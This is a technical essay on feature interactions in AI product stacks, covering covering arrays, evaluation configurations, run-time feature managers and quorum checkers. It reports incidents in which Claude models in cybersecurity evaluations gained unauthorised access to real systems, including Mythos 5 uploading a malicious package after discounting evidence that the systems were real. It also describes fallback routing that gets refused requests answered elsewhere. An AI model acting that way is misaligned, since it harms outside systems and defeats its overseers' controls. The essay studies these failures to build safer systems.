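These checks are possible because the language leaves out loops and any memory that changes between requests. A developer therefore can't use it to count requests, so could not write L's limit of two requests a minute. The failure of L with F depends on that count. Companies already use the language to route single requests, but the version for agents exists only as a prototype.

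*Lean4Agent* (2026) assumes that the model performs its own steps correctly, and checks whether each step of a workflow has what it needs from earlier steps. This check can reveal a step that relies on something no earlier step has established. For a safety property, it is more useful to assume that the model may write anything, because the property has to hold even when the model makes a mistake.

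State explosion remains a common limitation of model checking for agents, according to *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of this research. Some researchers ask a language model to do the verification instead, which is easier but gives no guarantee. As the survey points out, a model that writes an unsafe plan can also write a justification for it.

### Why a 1% miss rate gives no bound

Suppose M misses 1% of disallowed requests in a test. A formal model can use that rate to calculate how often the whole product fails, but the result is valid only if the other components do not change M's inputs.

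Let *D*(*x*) be the share of the test's disallowed requests that have the exact text *x*. Let *m*(*x*) be 1 if M misses *x* and 0 if it catches it. The miss rate is

Σ *D*(*x*) *m*(*x*) = 0.01.

If another component changes the shares to *D*′(*x*), the miss rate becomes Σ *D*′(*x*) *m*(*x*), which can be anything from 0 to 1. In the worst case, the component turns every disallowed request into one that M misses, so the miss rate is 1 even though M hasn't changed.

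The new miss rate can be bounded if no text becomes more than *r* times as common as it was in the test. Then *D*′(*x*) ≤ *r* *D*(*x*) for every *x*, and the new miss rate is at most *r* × 1%, or 5% for *r* = 5. But a retriever that attaches documents, or compaction that rewrites a conversation, can produce texts that were not in the test. For those texts *D*(*x*) = 0, so no value of *r* satisfies the inequality and the bound no longer applies. Real classifiers can be sensitive to such changes, as She and colleagues found when they attached encyclopaedia text to harmful questions.

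*Pandora's Toolbox* defines safety in a way that makes this dependence explicit. An agent is safe to degree ε if, for a stated distribution of inputs, the probability that it makes a dangerous request within *h* steps is below ε. Its designers have to say which inputs they expect, and the safety claim no longer applies if a component changes those inputs. The paper adds that the definition does not help against a malicious user, who will look for the rare inputs that lead to dangerous requests.

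A component's miss rate can rise without the product becoming less safe. Suppose M receives 100 disallowed requests and misses one. The company then puts a filter in front of M, and the filter stops 90 of the requests that M would have caught. M itself hasn't changed, but it now receives only ten disallowed requests and still misses one, so its miss rate rises from 1% to 10%. The product still lets through one of the 100 requests.

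Probabilistic model checkers can calculate with such rates, but someone has to supply the correct values. AgentGuard, which the survey describes, estimates the probabilities from a running agent's behaviour and checks properties against them. Its estimates can reflect changes in other components, but only after the changed product has handled enough requests for the difference to show.

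## Testing combinations of components

Only tests can measure how often a classifier or language model fails alongside particular components, and there are usually far too many combinations to try. A product with 20 components that can each be on or off has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 configurations, but only 190 pairs of components and 1,140 triples. Each configuration tests one setting of every pair and triple, so *combination testing* can cover these small combinations in a few runs.

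### Covering arrays

A *covering array* is a list of configurations that includes every combination of settings for every pair of components, or for every group of a chosen larger size. In the example stack, five configurations cover every pair of the four components around the models, while a complete test needs 16.

| Configuration | L | F | G | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Off | Off | Off | Off |
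| 2 | Off | On | On | On |
| 3 | On | Off | On | On |
| 4 | On | On | Off | On |
| 5 | On | On | On | Off |

Any two columns contain all four settings: both off, both on, and each on without the other. For 20 components, eight configurations are enough:

1. Switch everything off in the first configuration.
2. For each component, pick a different set of four of the other seven configurations, and switch the component on in those.

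Each component is on in a different set of four of the seven configurations. There are 35 such sets, so the method can handle up to 35 components. Any two components are both on in at least one configuration, because two sets of four can't fit into seven without overlapping. Each is also on in at least one configuration where the other is off, because their sets are different but the same size. Both are off in the first configuration.

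Tests that cover every pair of components can still miss a triple. For L, F and M alone, four configurations cover every pair of settings: one with all three off, and three with exactly two on. These tests would miss the failure that needs all three on. The five-configuration table has all three on in configuration 4, but only by chance. Covering every setting of every triple among 20 components can still take only 18 configurations.

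*An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) lists user inputs and external events, as well as components, as possible factors in a covering array. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) consider a device with 20 inputs that each have 10 possible values, which gives 10²⁰ combinations. One tool covered every pair of values in 180 tests. Covering every group of four might take about 20,000 tests.

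Each test also needs a way to judge the result. Kästner and colleagues suggest giving a component a test that it should pass whatever else is installed. In their blog example, the weather plugin's test would fail if the smiley plugin were also active. The equivalent for M is a fixed set of disallowed requests that should get no answer in any configuration that includes M.

### How many conditions a failure needs

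Testers have to decide whether to cover pairs, triples or larger groups. Kuhn and colleagues approached this by counting how many conditions had to coincide to trigger each known failure. They analysed 329 error reports from a large NASA data system and compared them with earlier studies:

- Among 109 recalls of medical devices, testing all pairs of settings could have revealed 97% of the flaws. Only three recalls needed more than two conditions, and none needed more than four.
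- In an early web browser and web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of the failures, and no failure needed more than six.

*Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, from NIST, the American standards agency where Kuhn works, calls this pattern the "interaction rule" and recommends covering groups of four to six. Testing only pairs is less reliable. Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) report that it revealed between 50% and 97% of faults, depending on the study.

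The rule may not hold for AI products. Kuhn and colleagues limit their argument to software that doesn't depend on complex sequences of events and whose inputs take a small number of distinct values. An agent's behaviour depends on everything that has happened in its session, and a prompt can take an enormous number of values. Testers normally handle large ranges by grouping values that the software should treat alike, but nobody knows how to group prompts reliably. Llama Guard 3 8B, for example, often changed its verdict when researchers reworded a text without changing its meaning.

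The data may also be skewed towards simple failures. The 109 medical recalls came from a set of 342, and the other 233 reports had too little detail to count the conditions behind each failure. Failures that need many conditions are harder to diagnose, so they are probably more common among those 233. Kuhn calls the evidence "certainly not conclusive" in *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures*.

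A failure involving few components can still depend on many conditions. L and F defeat M only when all three are on, the request is disallowed and the user is over the rate limit. These five conditions are within the range Kuhn and colleagues found, but pair testing guarantees coverage only of combinations of two. *TestifAI* (2026) notes that researchers have used combination testing on deep-learning systems mainly to produce varied inputs, not to model how the factors interact. Those studies therefore don't provide a comparable count for learned components.

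### Searching for failures in self-driving software

Testers can also use the result of each test to choose the next. Ben Abdessalem, Panichella and colleagues (2018) did this in *Testing Autonomous Cars for Feature Interaction Failures using Many-Objective Search*, with self-driving software from the company IEE. The software had four features: cruise control, traffic-sign recognition, pedestrian protection and emergency braking. All four could command the brakes and throttle, and an integration component decided which command took effect. The commands could conflict, for example when cruise control accelerated to follow the car ahead just as pedestrian protection tried to brake. IEE's engineers had written two alternative sets of rules for the conflicts they knew about, so the researchers had two versions to test.

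Each test was a simulated drive. It specified the starting positions and speeds of the car, a car ahead and a pedestrian, along with the position of a traffic sign and the thickness of the fog. A genetic algorithm repeatedly combined and altered the most promising drives, which it ranked by their progress through three stages:

1. The drive makes the integration component use a particular branch of its rules.
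2. The integration component replaces a feature's command with a less safe one, such as weaker braking.
3. The car violates that feature's safety requirement, for example by hitting the pedestrian.

The researchers counted a violation as an interaction failure only if it disappeared when the responsible feature ran alone, which is similar to the test for a cancellation. They ran the search and two simpler searches 20 times each on every version, with each run lasting 12 hours, for a total of 1,440 hours.

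| What guided the search | Average failures found, version 1 | Average failures found, version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| All three stages | 5.9 | 7.2 |
| Branches and safety violations | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| Branches only | 0.4 | 1.8 |

All three searches exercised every branch of the integration rules, so doing so did not guarantee finding the failures. IEE's engineers looked at four randomly chosen failures, confirmed that these were interactions they hadn't known about, and identified ways to correct the rules.

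This is good evidence for the search method but weak evidence about AI products. The features were executable models built in Simulink, an engineering tool, and Ben Abdessalem and colleagues do not describe them as machine-learned. The study covers two versions of one system, and nobody knows how many failures the search missed. *Who Tests the Testers?* (2026) describes a similar problem in testing AI agents' tool calls. Larger test budgets revealed more unsafe patterns, with diminishing returns, but did not achieve complete coverage.

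In a product stack, the router resembles the integration component, and engineers can read its rules. Measuring a near miss is harder. A simulator can show that the car passed two metres from the pedestrian, but a refusal reveals little about how close the model came to answering. A classifier's score could serve as the measure, though the search might then find mistakes in the classifier more often than dangerous answers. Researchers have nevertheless begun to use search methods on language-model applications. *STELLAR* (2026) compares its search with a method that uses groups of four features because covering every combination was infeasible.

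### Evidence from language-model agents

The largest study of pairs in AI agents tested skills, add-ons that give an agent instructions and tools. In *When Safe Skills Collide*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) collected 1,520 skills from a public registry, of which 651 passed a safety scan individually. The scanner flagged 22.25% of the 211,575 possible pairs of those 651 skills because their combined abilities matched a forbidden pattern, such as reading files and sending data over the network. But when people reviewed a sample of 200 matches, only about 18% (after weighting) were real risks. Scanning pairs is therefore more useful for choosing which ones to review than for deciding which are unsafe.

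The researchers then tested whether agents would act on some of the risky combinations. When asked directly to download a program and run it, Claude Haiku 4.5 started the task in all 39 trials and issued both steps in 36. Claude Opus 4.7 stopped after the download, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused. The choice of model affected compliance much more than the pair of skills did. In a control experiment, agents complied most often with no skills installed, in 17 of 18 trials. Removing the skills did not restore a refusal, so these results don't show that combining the skills cancelled a safety property.

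In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six models directly and inside three *scaffolds*, programs that organise a model's work into steps or divide it among several copies. Across 60,112 scored answers, two scaffolds changed the average safety score by less than a percentage point. The third, map-reduce, which splits a task into parts and combines the results, lowered it by 7.3 points. On questions about sycophancy, however, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Averaging those two models would give a gain of one point and obscure both changes.

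The models' safety may have changed by much less than these amounts, because map-reduce usually dropped the answer options from multiple-choice questions before passing them to the copies that did the work. Gringras found that switching between multiple-choice and open questions could alone change scores by about 5 to 20 points. Still, the results support his advice to test each configuration, because a model's direct score did not reliably predict its score inside map-reduce.

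Two protections can also work worse together than one does alone. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) varied whether the system prompt and the user's prompt emphasised security, and measured recall, the share of cases a model should have flagged that it did flag. Gemini 3 Flash had a recall of 52.8% with neither prompt emphasising security, 67.4% with only the user's prompt doing so, and 98.5% with only the system prompt. With both, recall fell to 85.7%. The usual measure of interaction compares the effect of the user's prompt in the two cases:

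(85.7 − 98.5) − (67.4 − 52.8) = −27.4 points.

That figure exaggerates the conflict, because if the two effects had added up, recall would have been 113.1%, which is impossible. But the 100% limit can't explain the drop from 98.5% to 85.7%, so adding the second prompt did make detection worse.

### The cost of random outputs

One run is enough to see where a deterministic router sends a request. A language model may refuse the same request nine times and answer it the tenth, so each configuration needs many runs. If the true failure rate is *p*, the probability of *n* independent runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To conclude with 95% confidence that *p* is below 0.1%, a tester needs

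0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 3,000.

Comparing two configurations is also expensive. Let their failure rates be *p*₁ and *p*₂. With the usual 5% significance level and 80% *power*, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size, each configuration needs about

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

| Aim | Runs per configuration |
|---|---|
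| Show that the failure rate is below 0.1%, with no failures observed | 3,000 |
| The same, with one failure observed | 4,700 |
| The same for eight configurations at once, with no failures observed | 5,100 |
| Tell a failure rate of 1% from 2% | 2,300 |
| Tell a failure rate of 0.1% from 0.2% | 23,500 |

The third row is higher because testing more configurations makes it more likely that at least one will pass by luck. If eight configurations each had a failure rate of exactly 0.1%, there would be a 34% chance that at least one got through 3,000 runs without a failure. At 5,100 runs each, the eight-configuration array needs about 41,000 runs, which is practical for short requests but probably not for agent tasks that take hours.

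The runs also have to vary as users' requests do, because running one prompt 3,000 times establishes a failure rate for that prompt only.

Engineers can save most of this effort by testing the routing separately, replacing the models with a stand-in that answers every request. If the routing is deterministic, each test in the covering array then needs only one run to check whether any disallowed request bypasses M. Only configurations that change what a classifier or model reads, such as those with a retriever or compaction, need thousands of runs.

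### Load, time and account state

A covering array of components can still miss failures that depend on how people use the product. If a tester sends one request at a time to an idle system, L never reaches its limit and F never acts, even though both are switched on. Load tests may not catch the failure either, because they tend to use harmless requests. To trigger it, the tester has to send disallowed requests at high volume.

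Suppose a tester adds four other conditions that have mattered in AI products: whether the classifier works, whether the account has quota left, whether the session is long enough for compaction, and whether answers are streamed. If the classifier has three states and every other condition has two, there are 48 combinations, but six tests are enough to cover every pair of states from different conditions.

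| Test | Classifier | Request rate | Quota | Session | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Working | Within limit | Left | Short | Whole |
| 2 | Working | Over limit | Used up | Compacted | Streamed |
| 3 | Too slow | Within limit | Left | Compacted | Streamed |
| 4 | Too slow | Over limit | Used up | Short | Whole |
| 5 | Down | Within limit | Used up | Short | Streamed |
| 6 | Down | Over limit | Left | Compacted | Whole |

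Test 1 resembles an ordinary test on an idle system. In the example stack, the plan would miss the conflict between L, F and M. The billing gate G acts before L counts any requests, so in tests 2 and 4, where the account has no quota, G sends everything to B and L never rejects a request. L acts only in test 6, where the classifier is down, so a tester would probably blame the outage for any unsafe answer.

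The array pairs "over limit" with "working" in test 2, but G prevents that pair from having any effect. Testers call this masking. To fix it, testers can add a seventh test with the classifier working, the user over the limit and quota left. The settings alone don't show the gap, so testers have to check the logs to see which components acted in each test.

### Which configuration an evaluation measures

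Evaluators often name only the model when they report a safety result, although the result may reflect several components. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, can retry a request on another Claude model when a classifier declines it. With that option on, the score reflects a combination of models. According to UK AISI's *Fallbacks*, Inspect records which model produced each response, so evaluators can separate the results by model afterwards.

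With the fallback option off, a refused task usually scores zero, just as it would if the model had tried and failed. In a test of hacking ability, a model could therefore seem incapable when a classifier had stopped it. Evaluators can make Inspect report refusals as errors instead. They also need to check where the model is running, because the fallback works only through Anthropic's API. On Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's platforms, Inspect gives a warning and ignores the setting, so the same command can test different configurations depending on the platform.

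The choice can change a score substantially. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports two results that the testing firm Vals AI obtained for Claude Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Fable 5 scored 93.18% with fallbacks to Opus 4.8, but 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. The difference on the firm's overall index was 0.22 points, so a reader who saw only that index would have missed the large difference on GPQA Diamond.

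The same model name can also refer to different configurations over time. When Anthropic re-released Fable 5 in summer 2026, the model scored 54.8% on a software engineering benchmark from the testing firm Mercor, about 10 points lower than in June. Mercor attributes the drop to a new cybersecurity classifier that sent more harmless coding requests to Opus 4.8.

Developers sometimes test one configuration and apply the results to another. In its system card, Anthropic reports how well Mythos 5, "and by extension Fable 5", resists malicious attacks on agents. This is reasonable as long as Fable 5's extra classifiers only block requests. Once a fallback hands a task to Opus 4.8, the result also depends on how well Opus 4.8 resists attacks. Anthropic found the two models broadly comparable, so the error is probably small. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) recommends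 that every benchmark report identify both the model and the software around it.

### Cybersecurity tests connected to the internet

A test set-up can itself be an unsafe combination of components. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected to it. They also ran without the classifiers that normally block cyberattacks.

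Removing those classifiers makes sense when measuring hacking ability in an isolated environment. Telling a model that it has no internet access is harmless if it is true. But the connection was open, which made the statement false, and no classifier was in place to stop the attacks. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents. It also found that Fable 5's classifiers would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. The open connection was itself a fault, so this was a mismatch within the set-up, not an interaction between parts that all worked as intended.

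The mismatch doesn't fully excuse the models. In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to operational failures because the models kept describing the internet as simulated. After further experiments, it concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. Claude Mythos 5, for example, uploaded a malicious package to the public repository for Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. Separate copies of Mythos 5, shown the evidence from that session piece by piece, judged 79% of it to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgment in about 1% of its steps.

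Anthropic also replayed the session from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to the upload. When given stronger evidence that the internet was real, the model acknowledged that possibility in about 88% of replays, up from 11%, but it continued in roughly 45% with or without that evidence. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was live stopped that route to the upload. A separate incident at UK AISI also suggests that misconfiguration wasn't the whole problem. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that UK AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model still took unauthorised actions.

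Anthropic's earlier tests had never included a cybersecurity exercise that both gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real and had no intended solution within its scope. A covering array would have helped only if somebody had listed those conditions as factors, and a tester who believes a network is closed has no reason to list "open" as a possible value.

Anthropic has since added such an exercise. In a replica of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated, which this time was true. Evaluators can't safely connect a model to real targets to test whether it would attack them, so they have to use simulated targets even though they want to know how the model would treat real ones.

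## Detecting and resolving interactions at run time

Tests before release can't cover a component that another company changes a week later. Telephone researchers therefore also developed methods that detect and settle conflicts while calls are in progress. Most of these methods use a *feature manager*, a run-time component that monitors the others and settles conflicts between them. As Calder and colleagues point out, a feature manager works on the real system instead of a model of it, and some versions can handle features with undisclosed code. But it slows every call, and it has to settle each conflict immediately, whereas engineers who find a conflict during design can rewrite a feature.

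### Prepared tables and recorded behaviour

The simplest feature managers look up their decisions in prepared tables. In one early design, engineers fill in tables describing how each pair of features relates, and the manager uses them to decide whether a second feature may start while the first is active. Another design, by Fritsche, gives each feature a role that specifies the effects the feature may have on a device. The manager checks for violations and looks up the resolution in a table.

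Tables are fast and predictable, but somebody has to fill them in, and adding a feature to a table of pairs requires a new entry for every existing feature. Calder and colleagues considered this a serious problem when several businesses supply the features.

Anthropic's default fallback setting, which chooses a model by the category of the refusal, is a modern table of this kind. Anthropic can fill it in because it built all the models. An equivalent table for the 400 models on OpenRouter would need 400 × 399 = 159,600 entries for each category of danger, because a fallback from one model to another may be safe even if the reverse is not. Anthropic does not publish the default routing in its list of models, so developers have to check each response to see which model answered.

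Tsang and Magill replaced handwritten tables with recordings. They ran each feature alone in an isolated environment and stored a "signature" of its behaviour. The manager then used these signatures to detect and resolve conflicts on the live network. The method also works for old software without reliable documentation, because engineers can record an entire exchange as if it were one feature.

An AI company could record a rented gateway in the same way. In the example stack, a recording of the rate limiter L alone would show that rejected requests get no answer. With the fallback F added, rejected requests get answers, and a manager could detect the difference from a single request.

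A language model's signature is much less useful. Llama 3 8B, for example, gave many more unsafe answers when An and colleagues added documents to its prompt. A manager could detect that change after hundreds of requests, but it couldn't use the signature to tell whether the next answer was unsafe.

### Trying out each response

Marples and Magill's method needs neither tables nor recordings. Their manager assumes that there is an interaction whenever more than one feature tries to handle the same event. Reiff-Marganiec (2002), in *Runtime Resolution of Feature Interactions in Evolving Telecommunications Systems*, explains how it works:

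1. The manager encloses each feature in a "cocoon", which can copy the feature and return it to an earlier state.
2. It sends each incoming event to all the features and collects their responses.
3. It feeds the first response back to copies of the features, in case that response triggers another one, and continues until no feature responds.
4. It rolls the features back and does the same with each of the other responses. The result is a tree of possible outcomes.
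5. It carries out the chosen branch by sending the real messages to the telephones.

Marples and Magill chose between branches with a simple order of precedence. If a conflict was new, a human operator had to pick the branch, and the manager reused that decision later. Reiff-Marganiec automated the choice with rules, including one that prefers branches that satisfy the most features.

Suppose such a manager receives the disallowed third request in the example stack and sends it to both L and the moderation layer M. L responds with a rejection and M with a refusal, so the manager detects an interaction. If it follows L's response, F sends the request to the small model B, which answers. If it follows M's response, the user gets a refusal. Giving M precedence over L therefore preserves the safety property. Choosing the branch that satisfies the most features would violate it, because the unsafe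 branch satisfies both L and F, while the safe one satisfies only M.

The manager finds this conflict only because it sends the request to M. In an ordinary gateway, L rejects the request before it reaches M. Marples called this a missed trigger interaction, in which one feature prevents another from receiving an event, and his method does not address it. To find such conflicts, a company would have to rebuild its gateway so that every component received every request.

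The method also assumes that trial runs have no lasting effects, apart from changes to a few known values such as the status of a telephone line. This is reasonable for routers and rate limiters, but not for an agent that sends an email during a trial run, since the manager can't unsend it. A language model may also produce a different answer on a second run, so the manager would have to deliver the answer from the trial rather than generate a new one.

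Marples's version needs one point that all messages pass through. Reiff-Marganiec considered this realistic for a company's private switchboard but not for the public network, and extended the method to networks with several points of control. An AI gateway resembles the private switchboard, except that a tool may call a model without going through the gateway.

### Negotiation between features

Other researchers had the features settle conflicts among themselves. In Griffeth and Velthuijsen's system, a software agent represents each feature, and the agents exchange proposals through a negotiator until all of them accept one. In MediaPath, a product from the Canadian telephone equipment maker Mitel, the agents instead write their intentions on a shared "blackboard", where other agents can read and change them. A later variant scores the desirability of each goal from 0 to 100 and selects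 the event with the highest score.

A blackboard could prevent some cancellations in AI products. M could write "disallowed" next to a request it has refused, and a fallback component could read the note and not act on the request. Anthropic's refusal categories already contain much of the necessary information. But the note works only if every vendor's router complies with it, and a router built to get refused requests answered would ignore it.

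Scores are a poor way to enforce a safety property. If M scored a refusal at 85 and F scored an answer at 90, the user would get the answer. Two vendors' scores may also not be comparable. Negotiation is better suited to goals that allow compromise, such as cost and speed.

*Runtime Resolution of Feature Interactions through Adaptive Requirement Weakening* (2023) describes another form of compromise, for drones. When the battery is low, a landing feature steers the drone towards the nearest land, while a delivery feature steers it along its route. The paper's resolver relaxes one or more requirements until it finds actions that don't conflict. In an AI product, a similar resolver might relax a two-second limit on response time so that a classifier could finish. The operator would have to mark "No disallowed request gets an answer" as a requirement that the resolver may never relax.

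### Fixed orders and default values

A system's design can also settle conflicts in advance. In Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave's Distributed Feature Composition (DFC), each feature is a separate box, and the system links the boxes for each call into a chain in a prescribed order. A box can pass a message on, absorb it or redirect the call without information about the other boxes. If a feature forwards the call, the new destination's features join the chain. DFC also reached customers, and Zave's page *Distributed Feature Composition* refers to a 2010 evaluation based on 12 years of experience and two major telecommunication systems.

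A fixed order makes the outcome predictable, but engineers still have to choose the right order. In the example stack, putting M at the entrance prevents every failure found in the formal analysis. Adding the new destination's features would not help by itself, because F and the billing gate G send requests to B, which has no moderation. An AI company may also control only part of the chain. A gateway operator can decide when its own classifier runs, but it can't change the order of components on a model developer's servers.

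Bocovich and Atlee (2014), in *Variable-Specific Resolutions for Feature Interactions*, instead resolve conflicts separately for each output. In their car software, cruise control may request acceleration while a speed-limit feature requests deceleration. A resolver collects all the requested values for acceleration and calculates one result, for example by taking the lowest. It works the same way regardless of which features made the requests, so engineers can add a feature without revising the resolver. Bocovich and Atlee needed only six resolvers for 24 features, which form 276 pairs.

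The lowest value isn't always the safest. When one feature steers right to keep the car in its lane and another steers left to stop it from swaying, Bocovich and Atlee suggest averaging the two steering commands. They also criticise priority schemes for discarding one feature's action entirely when a compromise might be possible.

Some outputs of a product stack suit this approach. If several components set a spending limit, the gateway can apply the lowest. If they set different deadlines for a moderation check, it can allow the longest. Choosing a model is harder because the outputs depend on one another. One resolver might pick model B because it is cheapest, while another picks the strictest moderation setting, which B doesn't have. *Continuous Variable-Specific Resolutions of Feature Interactions* addresses this problem in cars by resolving linked outputs together. Its simulator case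 study covered 15 features and three outputs.

### Why ending the call was good enough

Run-time methods were promising but rarely used. In their review, Calder and colleagues found only two apparent industrial implementations, MediaPath and the Touring Machine, which was a platform for Griffeth and Velthuijsen's negotiating agents. They found no conclusive study of industrial use. They suspected that engineers had dealt with most conflicts during design and that changing the network to support run-time methods cost too much. Kolberg and Magill blamed researchers for overlooking business concerns, since many methods required detailed knowledge of every service.

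Many of the methods resolved a conflict by ending the call. Calder and colleagues defended this by arguing that "a single call is very cheap". The caller may be annoyed but can dial again, while a sophisticated resolution takes longer to compute and may still confuse people.

A refusal in a chat product is similar, because the user loses one answer and can rephrase the question or look elsewhere. When two components disagree about a chatbot's reply, withholding it is often a sensible default, though not for someone in distress who needs help. Agents that act on other systems are different, and most current proposals for run-time control concern them.

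### A central policy layer

Raghav, Pandi and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)*, propose a modern feature manager for companies' AI agents. The authors all work for SuperAgentX AI. Every action goes to a central program as a description of who wants to do what, to which resource and in what context. The program finds all the matching rules and applies the strictest:

Deny > Approve > Allow > Default Deny.

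"Approve" means a person must approve the action first. For example, a rule might require an administrator's approval to delete a production database. If no rule matches, the program denies the action. A rule can also impose obligations, such as removing personal data or keeping an audit record.

Raghav and colleagues tested the program on nine decisions, including conflicts between rules, and it got all nine right. The median decision took about 3 milliseconds with 1,000 rules and 17 milliseconds with 5,000. Adding a tool that detects personal data increased the average to about 2.4 seconds. These tests show that the program can apply its order of precedence and how quickly it does so. They do not measure whether the layer prevents harmful actions, and the benefits for compliance and for coordinating several agents remain proposals.

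The program applies the order of precedence exactly, but its input may be inaccurate because, in the current version, a language model translates the user's request into an action and a resource. If the model misread a request to delete records as a request to read them, the program would apply the rule for reading. Raghav and colleagues report one example of a successful translation and acknowledge that they need a much broader test. They also list two unsolved problems: what to do when a required checking tool is unavailable, and how to prove that the rules don't conflict.

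### A quorum of checkers

A panel of language models could judge actions that fixed rules can't. In *Semantic Quorum Assurance*, He and Yu (2026) consider an agent that deletes a folder called "active" to free up disk space, not realising that it holds a database's only usable backups. The agent has permission to delete files and the command is valid, so an ordinary permission check allows the deletion.

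In He and Yu's system, an agent can't change anything directly. It submits a proposal with its evidence, and several models review it from different roles, such as security auditor or database administrator. The number of reviewers depends mainly on a risk score:

*R* = max(*B* × *P*, γ*I*, λ*D*).

*B* is the share of the system affected, *P* is the level of privilege required, *I* is how irreversible the action is, and *D* is how sensitive the data is, all on a scale from 0 to 1. The company sets the weights γ and λ. Missing or outdated evidence raises the score further. Low-risk proposals get two reviewers, and high-risk proposals get seven. A proposal passes if the weighted approvals reach a threshold and no reviewer in a critical role rejects it with high confidence. A separate gate then checks the signed votes before carrying out the action.

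He and Yu tested a prototype on invented proposals for managing cloud systems. The main results cover 250 safe and 120 unsafe proposals, each reviewed five times.

| Who checks the proposal | Unsafe proposals approved | Safe proposals rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 34.7% | 2.1% |
| The agent that made it | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| A quorum using one model | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| A mixed quorum without vetoes | 3.7% | 2.6% |
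| A mixed quorum with vetoes | 0.3% | 3.1% |

Having several copies of one model vote was no better than having the agent check itself, which suggests that the copies made the same mistakes. However, the one-model quorum used a compact model, so weaker judgement may explain part of the result. Unsafe approvals also rose to 14.8% when the reviewers had generic instructions instead of specific roles.

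The drop from 18.5% to 0.3% probably overstates the benefit of voting, because an agent reviewing its own proposal is a weak baseline. He and Yu also generated the proposals from templates, decided which were unsafe and left out the ambiguous ones. In a simulation with fully correlated reviewer errors, the mixed quorum approved 8.4% of unsafe proposals.

The median review took 1.45 seconds with two reviewers and 4.12 seconds with seven. With seven reviewers, an agent that needed 20 high-risk approvals in a row would wait about 82 seconds. That is tolerable for maintenance work and much faster than human review, although He and Yu assumed the 12-minute wait for human review and did not measure it.

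### Letting the most restrictive verdict win

Raghav and colleagues' order of precedence and He and Yu's vetoes are both versions of the rule that the strictest verdict applies when checkers disagree. The rule is easy to explain, and adding a checker can't make the combined verdict more permissive. It is a good default for a chatbot with a few accurate classifiers, but it doesn't settle every conflict.

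The rule works only if verdicts can be ranked by strictness. "Deny" is clearly stricter than "allow", but one component may require removing a customer's address from an email while another requires a person to approve the email. Neither verdict is stricter, and the sensible response is to do both. Raghav and colleagues can handle this case because they separate the decision from its obligations.

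A strict verdict must also be final and include its reason. If the gateway reports only L's rejection and not M's refusal, F will send the request to B, even though the two look equally strict because both leave the user without an answer. The rule therefore has to apply to every component that acts afterwards, including fallbacks in the customer's own code.

Each additional checker also adds wrongful refusals. If *n* checkers each wrongly reject a share *f* of harmless actions, and their errors are independent, the share that at least one rejects is

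1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

With three checkers and a false-rejection rate of *f* = 1% each, the chance that at least one wrongly rejects a harmless action is about 3%. Over 20 harmless actions, the chance of at least one wrongful rejection is 1 − 0.99⁶⁰, or about 45%. Correlated errors would lower that figure but also make the extra checkers less useful.

He and Yu's results show the same trade-off on a smaller scale. Vetoes cut unsafe approvals by 3.4 percentage points and raised wrongful rejections by 0.5 points. That looks very favorable in a test where almost a third of the proposals were unsafe. But if only 1,000 in a million proposals were unsafe, vetoes would stop 34 more unsafe proposals and wrongly reject about 5,000 more safe ones, or roughly 147 for each unsafe one stopped. This may still be worthwhile if the unsafe action would destroy a company's backups, but not if it would merely restart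 a server at a bad time.

Stopping an agent halfway through a task can do harm that ending a phone call did not. Suppose an agent has to open a firewall port, copy some files and close the port again. If a checker blocks the copying and ends the session, the port stays open. An agent that has cancelled a customer's order may also be stopped before it can issue the refund. Applying the strictest verdict to one step can leave the system in a worse state than finishing the task or never starting it.

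The best protection is to check the whole task before its first irreversible step. He and Yu's proposals help because they specify the intended changes and the conditions that must still hold afterwards. However, they evaluated proposals individually and did not test what happens when a reviewer rejects the fourth step of a task after approving three. For long tasks, developers should also prepare a way to undo or safely finish the work, and a checker should be able to pause the agent while that happens. Some actions, such as deleting the wrong files, still need to be stopped immediately.

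A fallback in the middle of an answer can also lead to a repeated action. Anthropic tells developers to remove the first model's calls to the application's own tools from the conversation before the next turn. If the application had already run one of those tools while the answer was streaming, the conversation would no longer include that action, and the fallback model might repeat it. Developers can avoid this by running tools only after the answer is complete.

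### Keeping settings attached to requests

Even a simple run-time rule can be hard to apply everywhere. Anthropic prefers putting the fallback setting in each request rather than in a shared flag, which can get out of sync with the program. Retry handlers and background workers need to include the setting too. If a handler resends a failed request without it, the retry has no fallback, and failed requests are the most likely to need one.

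Model calls made inside tools need separate configuration. If an agent on Fable 5 has a research tool that also calls Fable 5, the fallback setting on the agent's request doesn't apply to the tool's request, so a refusal there stands unless the developer has configured that call too. One turn can therefore produce several refusals, so Anthropic recommends a retry budget per request rather than per turn. Batch jobs, which process many requests together, don't support the server-side fallback, and a batch request that includes the setting returns an error.

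The same advice applies to safety checks. A moderation setting stored in a shared flag can get out of date in the same way. A tool that calls a model directly may bypass the company's gateway and any classifier that runs there.

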